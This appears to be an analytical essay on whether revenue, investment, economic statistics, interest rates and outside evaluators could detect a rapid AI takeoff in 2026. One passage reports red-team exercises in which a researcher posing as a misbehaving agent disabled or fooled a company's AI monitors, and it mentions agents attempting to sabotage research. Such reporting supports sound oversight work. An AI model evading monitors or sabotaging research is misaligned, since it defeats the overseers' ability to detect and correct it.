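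OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. Its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. But *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's own expectations. The last two reports therefore differ by almost $20 billion for around the end of September. OpenAI declined to say how it calculates its run rate.

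Epoch's index had the two companies' best models roughly tied in November, so the difference between their curves reflects competition more than capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's weaker third quarter on several models that customers disliked and on an impressive rival, OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that usage dips in summer. A customer who switches between the two companies changes both curves without affecting takeoff. The combined revenue of all the leading companies would be a better indicator than either curve, if they all calculated it the same way.

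### From revenue to automated coding

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added revenue to its methods for forecasting the Automated Coder. The method starts from an observed pattern. So far, the leading AI developer's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(gain in index points ÷ 15)

The forecasters tie revenue to a capability index instead of to the date so that the forecast can respond to other changes. The index and revenue both rise more slowly if data-centre construction slows, and faster if AI speeds up research.

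They then adjust for an expected slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, from about tenfold a year over several years to an assumed 5 to 7 times a year. If the index rises 15 points a year, as they also assume, a tenfold increase in revenue would then correspond to a rise of 18 to 21 points in the index instead of 15. Some slowdown was likely because a company can grow by taking customers from the market leader only until it becomes the leader itself. Anthropic was still smaller than OpenAI in December 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that its revenue might pass OpenAI's within a year.

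Finally, the forecasters guess how much the leading company will be earning when AI can replace its human programmers, and read off the date when the curve reaches that amount. This guess is the weakest step, because past revenue shows how quickly sales grow but not how high they will be when coding is automated. The table shows how many months revenue would take to grow from $81 billion to three possible totals, chosen here only for illustration.

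| Revenue when coding is automated | At 2.4 times a year | At 5 times a year | At 7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| $1 trillion | 34 | 19 | 15 |
| $3 trillion | 50 | 27 | 22 |

The first column uses Anthropic's actual pace between July and October. A tenfold error in the total moves the date by 17 months if revenue grows fivefold a year, and by more than two and a half years at the recent pace.

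The link between capability and revenue has also weakened since the forecast. The best index score rose by 6.5 points between Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September. On the historical curve, that should multiply the leader's revenue by 2.7, from $47 billion to about $127 billion, but revenue had reached only $81 billion by the end of October. Customers may need more than two months to find uses for a better model, in which case revenue will catch up during 2027. If it doesn't, the historical relationship between capability and revenue has changed.

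Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that the project's three methods, which use revenue, coding uplift and time horizons, gave almost the same answer for the Automated Coder, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence if the three share a cause. *METR Time Horizons* notes that revenue, time horizons and effective compute have been growing about tenfold a year, which could be a coincidence. All three methods also use the same model of effective compute, and the same people chose the inputs. The project gives uplift the most weight, partly because the level that corresponds to automated coding is clearer for uplift than for revenue.

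### Prices and margins

Revenue depends on prices as well as on how much work AI does. If a company cuts its prices by two-thirds and customers use three times as much AI, revenue stays flat. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may have to reduce prices. Most of its customers pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

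Margins have had a larger effect so far. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, but the cost of serving its customers was only 2.35 times as high, so each dollar of serving cost brought in about six times as much revenue. Some of that gain reflects capability, because people pay more for a better model, and some reflects software that runs more cheaply. Neither can keep multiplying revenue sixfold every year. Once revenue per dollar of serving cost levels off, sales can grow only as fast as the computing power available to customers, and a curve fitted to the earlier years will be too steep.

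Companies can also increase revenue by operating at a loss. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion on revenue of just over $10 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). The loss includes research spending, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its services below cost. But it does mean that revenue alone can't show whether customers would pay enough to cover the cost of providing the product.

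### Could revenue flatten because a takeoff has begun?

A company whose AI had become very good at research might move chips from serving customers to running its own AI agents. Its sales could then stall just as AI progress sped up. This is an inference from incentives, and no company has reported doing it. If it's right, flat revenue could be a sign of either a disappointing product or the start of a fast takeoff.

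Anthropic's accounts suggest that it would have little reason to divert computing power from customers to research while it can still buy chips. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Moving half of the customers' share to research would have increased research computing by about 12%, which would have sped up software progress by about 5% under Ryan Greenblatt's formula. If revenue had fallen in proportion, Anthropic would have lost about $8 billion, enough to rent nearly seven times as much computing power as it had diverted.

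*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. So it could still get more capacity by paying extra. If there were no more chips to rent, the only quick way to expand research would be to use chips that serve customers.

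Outsiders could tell the two kinds of stall apart by looking at prices. A company that is diverting chips has more demand than it can serve, so it should raise prices, limit usage or turn customers away, while a company with an unpopular product should offer discounts. OpenAI's autumn stall looks like the second kind. Forlini reports that testers disliked GPT-6.2 and that a Google model was gaining market share. OpenAI also missed its own targets, which it would presumably have lowered if it had planned to serve fewer customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company cut the amount it hoped to raise from investors to no more than $20 billion, whereas a company that believed it was months from superintelligence would probably want more money.

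Revenue is therefore a one-sided indicator. Two more years of fivefold growth would take Anthropic's revenue to about $2 trillion, which would be very hard to explain if AI were useful only for neat, well-defined tasks. Slow growth would be much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff.

### Investment as a record of expectations

Capital spending shows what executives and investors expect AI to earn, years before anyone knows whether they are right. For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion for the same four companies in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

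These are enormous sums, but they don't necessarily reflect a belief in fast takeoff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic, for example, had committed by November to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of that cost before the end of 2030. That is a little over $100 billion a year. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculates that Anthropic earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. To keep that ratio, it needs average revenue of a little over $200 billion a year through 2030, which is less than three times its current run rate. At fivefold annual growth, its run rate would reach that level within eight months.

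So the contracts make sense even if growth slows a great deal, but they don't show that Anthropic expects it to. There may not have been more chips to order, and the company can sign more contracts later, as Mowshowitz thinks it must. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply, but this is weak evidence of what management privately expects, because lawyers put every plausible risk into a prospectus. Mowshowitz, by contrast, reads the company's core business plan in the prospectus as recursive self-improvement, without which the company says it would lose to its rivals.

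A bubble and a coming takeoff look much the same in these figures. Investors who expect superintelligence and investors who only expect to resell soon at a profit both buy shares today. In both cases, share prices rise, companies borrow to build data centres, and losses seem acceptable. A single investment can also affect several figures. Ehsan points out that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic comes back to them as cloud spending. An investment by Amazon can therefore raise Anthropic's valuation, Amazon's cloud revenue and the apparent need for new data centres, so these are not three independent signals.

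Chip rental prices distinguish a bubble from a takeoff better than share prices do. In a bubble, companies build more computing capacity than customers and researchers can use, so rental prices should fall as new data centres open. In a takeoff, rental prices should hold up because each extra chip can run another useful research agent. The premium Anthropic paid in the third quarter is evidence against a glut at that time, but ordinary customer demand would explain it just as well as a takeoff.

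Share prices react to too many other things to be a reliable sign of how quickly AI is improving. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12%. Forlini attributes the falls in AI stocks to the report on OpenAI's revenue and to a Senate hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive had testified the day before. Neither was news about AI progress. Even a crash wouldn't rule out a takeoff. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet kept spreading. A crash could still delay a takeoff by cutting off the money for chips.

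### Adoption by firms and workers

MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that more than 60% of US AI users say they use it for work. Because this is a share of AI users rather than of workers, it could stay the same while the number of workers using AI doubled. It also counts someone who uses AI to rewrite one email a week the same as someone who directs a dozen agents.

Spending by business customers is a better measure of how deeply they use AI. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. About 250 customers pay more than $10 million a year. Many of the 11,900 may be existing customers who increased their spending, because Rijo also reports a net revenue retention of about 900%. By the usual definition, this means customers from a year earlier now pay about nine times as much. Anthropic's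 total revenue grew 12-fold, so roughly three-quarters of it would come from businesses that were already customers. The growth seems to come mainly from early adopters using far more AI, and much less from new firms adopting it.

Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee more finished work. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, there was more than twice as much coding activity per release as before. Programmers may have put the extra work into improving existing products, or much of it may have been held up by testing, review and decisions about what to build.

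METR and Anthropic found a similar pattern inside the laboratory, where eight times as much code went with progress about twice as fast. In both cases, most of the gain in coding does not carry through to the final result. A 30% increase in releases is a modest improvement for the software industry, but a twofold speed-up matters far more to an AI company because its product can then do more of the research.

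### Slow customers, fast laboratories

A takeoff driven by automated research needs only a few companies to adopt AI thoroughly, and those companies are the best placed to do it. Their staff get each new model first, and a mistake usually wastes only some computing time. A hospital or a bank has to protect confidential records, satisfy regulators, retrain people and work out who is responsible when the AI is wrong. If this takes a firm two years and a takeoff lasts ten months, the firm will still be installing a system it chose before the takeoff began.

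Low adoption in the wider economy is almost as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, at least at first. High adoption isn't decisive either, because a technology can spread very quickly, as smartphones did, without being able to design better versions of itself.

Slow adoption could still affect a takeoff, because companies need revenue to keep paying for chips. For now they have large reserves. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, but it has about $130 billion, according to Forlini, enough for almost three years at that rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's reserves at $131 billion. Disappointing sales could therefore cut off funding for a takeoff that needed five years of rising investment, but probably not for one that was over in a year.

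## Would national economic statistics show a takeoff?

If AI transforms hospitals, banks and factories as well as the companies that build it, the change will show up in national figures for output, productivity and pay. Government agencies have collected these figures for decades, which makes new trends easier to tell from old ones than with a measure that began in 2025. But most of the figures will lag, because they can change only after businesses have put AI to use.

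### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021) sets out which signs to look for in economic data. It defines a singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year. At that rate the economy doubles in about four years, the doubling time Paul Christiano uses in his definition of takeoff.

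The argument uses two inputs, labour and capital. Capital means machines, buildings, software and other things that help produce goods and services, and it includes AI. The basic formula is standard in economics:

output growth = *α* × growth in effective capital + (1 − *α*) × growth in labour

Effective capital is the quantity of capital adjusted for its quality, and *α* is roughly capital's share of national income. If effective capital grows 10% a year and the workforce doesn't grow, output grows 4% a year when *α* is 0.4 and 8% when it is 0.8.

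Whether capital's share of income (*α*) rises depends on how easily capital can replace labour. If it can do so easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), production keeps shifting towards capital and *α* approaches 1. The extra output also pays for more capital, so growth keeps accelerating. If capital replaces labour poorly, labour becomes the bottleneck, *α* falls, and better computers eventually make little difference to growth. A takeoff driven by automation should therefore raise both productivity growth and capital's share of income.

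Wages can rise even as workers' share of income shrinks. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, after 80 years wages were growing by 200% a year, even though capital was on course to receive nearly all income.

Nordhaus applied six tests to American data that ended in about 2015.

| Test | Result | Singularity if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Unclear | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | – |
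| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | About 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | – |
| Information technology is a growing share of capital | Yes | More than a century away |
| Official figures are missing a productivity boom | No | – |

The 2100 date comes from assuming that capital's share keeps rising by just under half a percentage point a year until it reaches 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in the simulation. This is a strange way to forecast a singularity because it assumes no acceleration. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change. The tests are more useful as a list of things to watch than for predicting when a takeoff will happen.

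### Stanford's tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the six tests and adds others, for a total of 12 indicators. The lab later renamed its Takeoff Tracker the Transformation Tracker. It dropped capital relative to output as an indicator because nobody knows whether the ratio should rise or fall. The ratio might rise at first, if data centres multiply long before they raise output much, but it should fall later as each unit of capital produces more.

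For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how far the indicator normally strays from it. They use this to simulate thousands of possible paths after 2019, then check where the average of the past year's actual data falls among them. A value between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and anything higher counts as strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and one between the 20th and 80th percentiles is neutral.

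Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong as of May 2026. By the 1 July update, real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild.

| Evidence, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
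| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in output per hour; growth in total factor productivity; energy use; capital's share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

The lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation in either version. A fifth of the simulated values lie above the 80th percentile, so on average two or three of the 12 indicators should look unusual by chance.

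The two strong readings have a simpler explanation than AI. After 2019, the simulated paths stay centred on the trend's 2010 level instead of continuing the trend, so an indicator that has risen steadily since the 1990s will drift out of its simulated range even if nothing new happens. Suppose a share rises by 0.3 percentage points a year and rarely strays more than 2 points from its trend. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level, and the tracker would classify that as strong evidence.

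The researchers did this on purpose, because they want a persistent trend to count as evidence. That makes sense for testing whether the economy is moving in the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. It is much less useful for judging takeoff speed, because the capital share was already rising in Nordhaus's data years before ChatGPT. Nordhaus also warned that housing or measurement errors might explain much of the rise. The lab itself describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

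Four of the other ten indicators gave mild evidence in July. If the ten were independent and nothing had changed, four or more would do so about one time in eight. They aren't independent, because building data centres raises both the amount of computing equipment and the demand for electricity, so the result is even less surprising.

The electronics indicator matters more than a simple count of indicators would suggest. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines could build more machines without human help, that share would approach 100%. In July it was flat or falling slightly. That would be very hard to reconcile with a physical economy that could expand without people, though it could be consistent with a takeoff confined to software.

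### The third quarter of 2026

The newest US figures show output growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Adding up incomes instead of spending gives 4.4%, so the strong quarter probably isn't a measurement error.

One quarter of fast growth is poor evidence of a lasting increase. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. If quarterly growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points, it takes about 16 quarters, or four years, to distinguish a permanent one-point increase from normal variation. Growth of 19% a year would be detectable almost immediately.

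Investment was one of the main contributors to the increase. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI it runs never proves useful, so AI spending can raise growth before AI raises productivity. Imported chips don't have this effect, because the national accounts subtract imports.

Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, is closer to the subject of Nordhaus's theory. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it rose 2.1% over the year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). On 8 December, the bureau raised this to 2.4%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). For the third quarter alone, the annual rate went from 3.6% to 4.9%. The revision came mostly from the higher estimate of output, so the output and productivity figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

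Output grew quickly while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month on average. Automation would produce this pattern, but so would a construction boom in a cautious job market. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concluded that AI's effect on national productivity was still small. It attributes the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of the analysis dates from June, so the paper can't explain the third quarter.

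A change should appear in individual industries first. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the overall economy. If a sector makes up 5% of the economy and its productivity growth rises by ten percentage points, national productivity growth rises by only about half a point, which could easily go unnoticed.

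Payroll records are another place to look for early signs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses data from ADP, which handles pay for one in six American workers. Since ChatGPT's launch, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Total employment across all ages has grown even in the most exposed occupations. Some other researchers attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, and others find no link between exposure to AI and total employment. Even if AI is the cause, the fall would not distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one, because either could just as easily begin with junior jobs.

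Nordhaus measured a slow rise in capital's share of national income, and workers' share falls as capital's rises. A slow decline in workers' share would therefore only continue that trend. A fall of two or three percentage points in a single year would be several times faster and much harder to explain without automation.

### Would investors see it coming?

Interest rates are the one indicator on Stanford's list that could move years before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should jump if investors expect AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to offer more. In its simplest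 form:

real interest rate ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* is how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly risk of death. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, *g* is 2% and *δ* is zero, the rate is 3%.

If investors become certain that growth will be 30% a year, Chow and colleagues' threshold for explosive growth, in the last two of the next ten years, the ten-year rate rises to 8.6%. If they think there is only a one-in-ten chance of this, the rate rises to about 3.4%. Ordinary economic news could cause that smaller change, so the method can detect widespread confidence in an imminent takeoff but not a growing suspicion of one.

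Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, whose yields measure real rates. When rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap, though surveys of growth forecasts also supported the link. They consider share prices much harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction lowers share prices further.

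Economists disagree about whether a takeoff would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI affects people differently. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe assets falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Rates could fall because someone who expects AI to take their job has good reason to save more, even if the economy is about to boom.

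Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that economic growth can take several forms. If AI mostly made existing goods cheaper, extra money might matter less in the future. If it offered something new, such as decades of extra healthy life, people might save heavily to afford it. Critics of the extinction half of the argument doubt that people who fear the end of the world really spend their savings, since they would need the money if they turned out to be wrong.

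Interest rates also rise for reasons other than investors expecting a takeoff. Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve was expected to raise its main rate to between 4% and 4.25% in December. Companies that borrow to build data centres also push rates up, even if their investments later fail. The move from neutral to mild on Stanford's tracker is therefore weak evidence that investors expect a takeoff.

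Low 30- to 50-year rates are also hard to interpret because they could mean either that transformative AI is a long way off or that markets are badly wrong about it, as Chow and colleagues pointed out in an earlier forum post. An investor who believes markets are wrong can try to profit from the mistake, but a government that relies on the bond market for warning will react as late as the market does.

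### Growth could come after the point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that world GDP is a poor measure of takeoff even in principle, and that the event that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of more capable AI, but they may need different capabilities and take different amounts of time to follow, so the claim that they will arrive together needs an argument.

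Kokotajlo describes several ways the point of no return could come before economic statistics show a takeoff. AI might learn to persuade politicians before it learns to run factories. A system that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction, yet be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. Or research might advance so quickly that a dangerous system arrives while businesses are still installing products based on AI several generations older.

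His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850.

The best reply to Kokotajlo is that he should have looked at the leading country's economy instead of the world's. A commenter pointed out that Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, more than twice as fast as the world's and nearly three times as fast as Britain's had in the previous five centuries. Population was a reasonable guide to total output before industrialization, so someone watching the leading countries could have seen something unusual happening. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading country's output was the better measure, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

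The commenter's modern equivalent was an American economy that doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, with the world becoming visibly strange during the second doubling. Growth of 4.3% a year, if it lasted, would double output in a little over 16 years. In a takeoff that slow, governments would get several years of useful evidence from national statistics.

National economic statistics would be almost no help in detecting a takeoff that lasted ten months. If one had begun on 1 July 2026, the estimate of 4.3% growth for its first three months would have come out on 25 November, when the takeoff was nearly half over. Even then, the estimate might not have shown the takeoff, because other businesses adopt AI more slowly than its developers do. Normal growth would therefore not be good evidence that no takeoff was under way.

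National statistics can confirm or refute claims that AI has already changed the wider economy. A government could sensibly use them to decide when to change taxes on capital or increase support for people who lose their jobs. It shouldn't use them to trigger an emergency plan for dealing with events inside an AI company.

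## Who collects the signals, and how far can they be trusted?

Government statisticians publish their methods and earn the same whether growth turns out fast or slow. Most other signals come from people with more at stake. AI companies know the most about automated research, but they also want to impress investors and reassure regulators, and outsiders usually need the companies' permission to check their claims.

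| Collector | What it gathers | How often | Access | Funding | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Code, agent use, staff surveys, internal test scores | When they choose | Everything in their own company | Customers and investors | Reviewers they let in; regulators, in part |
| METR | Time horizons, developer trials, reviews of company claims | With major models and as projects finish | Released models; internal models and records by consent | Donations and a small EU contract | Anyone can reanalyse the published data; few can see the rest |
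| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, computing power, spending | Continuously | Mostly public sources | Mostly one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving | Anyone who can run the same tests |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts built on other people's data | About every quarter | Mostly public sources | The Survival and Flourishing Fund and a major private donor | Anyone, by changing the inputs or waiting |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Output, interest rates, capital, jobs | Monthly | Official statistics and private payroll data | Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others | Anyone, for the official statistics |
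| Government institutes | Tests of powerful models; in the EU, companies' safety documents | Mostly around major releases | By agreement in the US and Britain; legal powers in the EU | Taxpayers | Their governments; the public sees what they publish |

### Who pays the outsiders

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a lot of free tokens from the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its funders. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. An insider's account in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced", struggling to build benchmarks fast enough or even to read all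 of developers' safety claims.

Epoch AI has closer commercial ties to the companies it measures. Its *Funders* page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including developing FrontierMath with OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score on the hardest versions of FrontierMath. Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a project, and it publishes its sponsors. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Its largest supporter by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given it nearly $48 million since 2022.

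The AI Futures Project also recommends policies to the US government, which Epoch refuses to do. In 2025 the project received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, according to Manifund's *AI Futures Project* page. Campaigning for a policy doesn't make a forecaster wrong, but it is a reason for readers to check the forecast's inputs more carefully.

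These groups are less independent than the table suggests. Coefficient Giving pays for both Epoch's index and Stanford's economic indicators, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Epoch, METR and the AI Futures Project. There is some overlap in people too, as METR's staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for software progress others have used to interpret METR's results. When these groups agree, it may be because they have read the same drafts and argued with the same people. Shared funding hasn't produced uniform findings, though. METR published its trial showing that AI slowed programmers down, which was awkward for anyone expecting a fast takeoff.

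### How the figures go wrong

An AI company may want to appear to be progressing quickly to investors and safe to regulators. In 2026, Anthropic expressed more confidence that it was below its twofold threshold in its public risk report than in the private version or in what it told investors. All three statements could be honest, but someone who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold.

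Anthropic also has a stake in the rules on disclosure. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards and greater transparency from developers (Anthropic, 2026). Such rules would require less change from Anthropic than from a competitor that publishes little, although they could still be good rules. The company also publishes information that embarrasses it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers.

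Definitions cause errors that are harder to notice. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, because its researchers' tools change so quickly. Suppose the figures cover 70% of agent use in January and 90% in August. The published figure would rise by 29% even if researchers used agents exactly as much as before. This couldn't explain the very large increases OpenAI reported, but it could easily create or hide a change large enough to matter for detecting an acceleration.

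Changes in how people work can also make a good measure obsolete. METR's trials timed how long programmers took to finish each task, but METR (2026) found that many of them now run several agents on different tasks at once. If a programmer runs three tasks during the same hour, it is unclear whether they spent an hour on each or twenty minutes.

When a figure triggers a rule, whoever reports it has an incentive to manipulate it. One of Anthropic's indicators fell just short of the doubling that its safety policy treats as a threshold. There is no evidence that anyone adjusted the number, but doing so would be easy. For example, progress of 30 points a year is a doubling if the earlier pace was 15, but only a 1.9-fold increase if the company chooses a slightly later baseline period and gets 16.

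Companies can also change what happens when they reach a threshold. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic's rewritten safety policy no longer promises to pause development if the company thinks its models are unsafe. A legal threshold would be harder to rewrite, so companies would have more reason to manipulate the measurement instead. If a law limited the share of experiments designed by AI, for example, a company could have a person sign each design and count it as human. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, partly because each has different weaknesses. If a company relabelled its experiments this way, a measure of how its researchers spend their time would still show them spending most of the day approving designs.

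### On whose terms do evaluators get in?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broadest access any outside group has had. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI, and about trends in the pace of progress. METR then wrote a confidential report for each company. According to Backlist's repost of METR's summary, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which private evidence METR made public but had no editorial control.

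Under these terms, a company can't change METR's conclusion, but it can withhold the evidence readers would need to judge that conclusion. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, for example, the most informative evidence stayed secret. METR's scrutiny of what companies withhold also varies between reviews. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on sabotage risk and commented on the redactions, but when METR reviewed the company's evidence on automated research, it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave private material out.

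That review shows why access matters. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion of very low risk if it had relied only on the published evidence. Its own tests of the model persuaded it otherwise, as did the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a field of research. A reader with only Anthropic's report couldn't have known whether the company had a weak case or had presented a good one badly.

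Sometimes only people working inside an AI company can find the flaws in its monitoring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, though monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. GovAI wants companies to collect figures on how often agents try to sabotage research, but those figures can't be more reliable than the monitors that detect the attempts.

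All this access depends on the companies' consent, so a company that expects an unflattering result can decline. xAI wasn't among the four companies in METR's report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has the authority to request an outside review of its risk reports, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the Trust didn't request one for the August report. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway.

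Companies have some legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing information with outside evaluators. An evaluator that holds the secrets of four competing laboratories is an obvious target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What the law requires

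In January 2026, Toner and colleagues judged that information about research automation came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases", and that the first transparency laws didn't focus on it. Later laws have changed this only a little.

California's SB 53 took effect that same month. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

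None of these duties covers research automation. A company must assess the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't have to report how much of its research AI does or how quickly its models are improving. Both can change enormously while the assessed risk stays low, and METR thought this had plausibly happened with Anthropic's July models. California would have learned almost nothing about takeoff from an accurate summary that rated the risk as low.

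A developer must publish a public report before it deploys a new frontier model, but the law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps for its own research. If companies stop releasing their best models during a fast takeoff, the public will lose this source of information when it is most needed.

An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments to the state's bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure and contractors from the whistleblower protections. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

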